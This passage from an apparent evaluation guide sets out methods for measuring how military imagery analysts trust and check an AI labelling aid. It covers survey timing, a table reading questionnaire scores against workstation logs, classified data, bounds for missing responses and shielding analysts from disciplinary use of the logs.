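- whether time and orders left a real choice about using the labels
- why the analyst did not open the raw image, if they often skipped it.

Some surveys should follow events such as a software update or news of a serious error. Others should follow randomly chosen shifts, because surveys given only after failures will record low trust with no baseline for comparison. Analysts should answer at the end of the shift or in the next quiet period. Asking about trust while they are working could make them check the next few labels more carefully, which would change the behaviour the log is meant to measure. Leaving out the survey on some random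 shifts would show whether it has this effect.

The questionnaire's wording should stay the same throughout the evaluation, and the evaluator should match each completed form to the decisions logged in the hours before and after it. A trust score is more useful if it predicts how operators will check the AI's output on the next shift than if it only reflects mistakes made on the previous one.

### Reading the two together

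Trust and reliance are so weakly linked that questionnaires and logs often disagree, and the evaluator has no reason to assume that a mismatch means somebody answered dishonestly. It is better to list the possible explanations for each combination of questionnaire and log results, then look for data that would distinguish them.

| Survey and log | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
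| High trust, frequent checking | Procedure demands the checks; the analyst is sensibly sampling; the checks are a formality; the analyst is flattering the aid | See whether checks last longer and lead to overrides when the aid is wrong |
| High trust, unexamined acceptance | Over-reliance; the images are easy; the aid really is that good | Measure the share of the aid's errors accepted, on clear and hazy images separately |
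| Low trust, unexamined acceptance | No time; orders; little confidence in one's own skill; a raw image that loads slowly | Compare quiet and busy shifts, then ask why the analyst skips the image |
| Low trust, frequent overrides | The aid is poor; the analyst is highly skilled; the analyst rejects good labels | Use blind re-review to find the share of overrides that were right |
| Trust falls, behaviour stays the same | Analysts cannot act on their doubts; their standards have risen; the log misses the change | Make the aid optional in training, and repeat the survey with a fixed description of an imaginary aid |
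| Trust stays the same, acceptance rises | Easier images; a better aid; analysts have stopped looking | Compare acceptance and dwell on images of similar difficulty under the same software |

The third row is probably the most urgent for a commander, because analysts are passing on labels they doubt. Suppose analysts with low trust scores open the raw image before 20% of their decisions on busy shifts and 75% on quiet ones. Time pressure is then the most likely cause, and extra staff would help more than warning analysts about complacency. If they open it before 20% of decisions on both kinds of shift, the evaluator should look at the orders, the image loading time and the questionnaire answers about self-confidence.

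The first row can mislead in the other direction. A high trust score with a high verification rate looks ideal, but the checks may have become a formality, and the evaluator needs ground truth to detect this.

These readings work best for groups, because with ten errors per analyst the evaluator could place someone in the wrong row by chance.

### Secrecy and missing data

Security classification affects the surveys as well as the imagery. The Army's tabletop discussions took place in a classified space, and staff had to screen the transcripts for sensitive information. An analyst who explains why a label was wrong may mention a sensor or a location, so written answers need the same protection as the images. The simplest arrangement is to do the analysis on the classified network and release only totals, after checking that those for small groups do not reveal sensitive information.

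Secrecy also limits who can re-review cases. In a small, restricted programme, the only people with clearance may be the analysts' colleagues, who might recognise a case they have already discussed. The evaluator can ask reviewers to mark images they remember, then drop those from the sample. Reviewers may also see intelligence that the analyst was never allowed to see. If that intelligence shows the aid was wrong, the case still counts as an error by the aid, but it does not show that the analyst could have caught it. The records should therefore list what was actually there separately from what the analyst could have known.

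Data often go missing for reasons that affect the result. The Army's live-fire trial of the drone ended when all three aircraft had broken, and a malfunction kept two of six soldiers from completing a round of practice with the robot. Leaving out soldiers whose machine failed would remove some of those with the best reason to distrust it. Similarly, a logging system may lose its connection during the busiest part of an attack, when analysts have the least time to check the AI's output.

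An evaluator can show how much such gaps might matter by calculating the highest and lowest possible acceptance rates. Suppose the aid made 100 errors, the log lost the analysts' responses to 20 of them, and the analysts accepted 62 of the other 80, or 77.5%. The true rate would be 82% if they had accepted all 20 of the errors with missing responses, and 62% if they had accepted none. Reporting that range is more honest than treating the missing responses as typical, unless the evaluator knows why they are missing.

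### Fear of punishment

An analyst who thinks a log could end their career has good reason to act differently while being logged. They may open every image briefly, or accept a doubtful label because an override attracts attention. They may also give the aid a high trust score to match. The log and the questionnaire would then both be misleading, but their agreement would look like evidence that they were accurate.

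Before the first shift, the unit needs a written rule that the evaluation data will be used only to improve the aid, the training and the procedures. As with any trust questionnaire, someone outside the chain of command should handle the data and give commanders only group results. That person replaces names with codes and holds the key, which the evaluator needs to match surveys with logs. Analysts can see their own figures privately, with the margin of error.

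The sample-size calculation also supports this rule. Ten errors are too few to reliably distinguish a careless analyst from an unlucky one, so a commander who disciplined people on that basis would often pick the wrong person.

The rule cannot guarantee complete secrecy. If a strike kills civilians, investigators may have the legal power to demand the log, and analysts should know this from the start. The evaluator can keep the survey answers separate from the operational record, which the force would hold anyway, and destroy the key to the survey codes once the matching is complete.

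Voluntary participation is harder to guarantee in a unit than in a laboratory. Ranes and colleagues had a review board's approval and each aviator's written consent. An analyst on operations cannot easily refuse to use a workstation that keeps a log, but can refuse a survey without harming the mission. The form should let analysts decline the survey, and the person who holds the codes should not tell the commander who declined.
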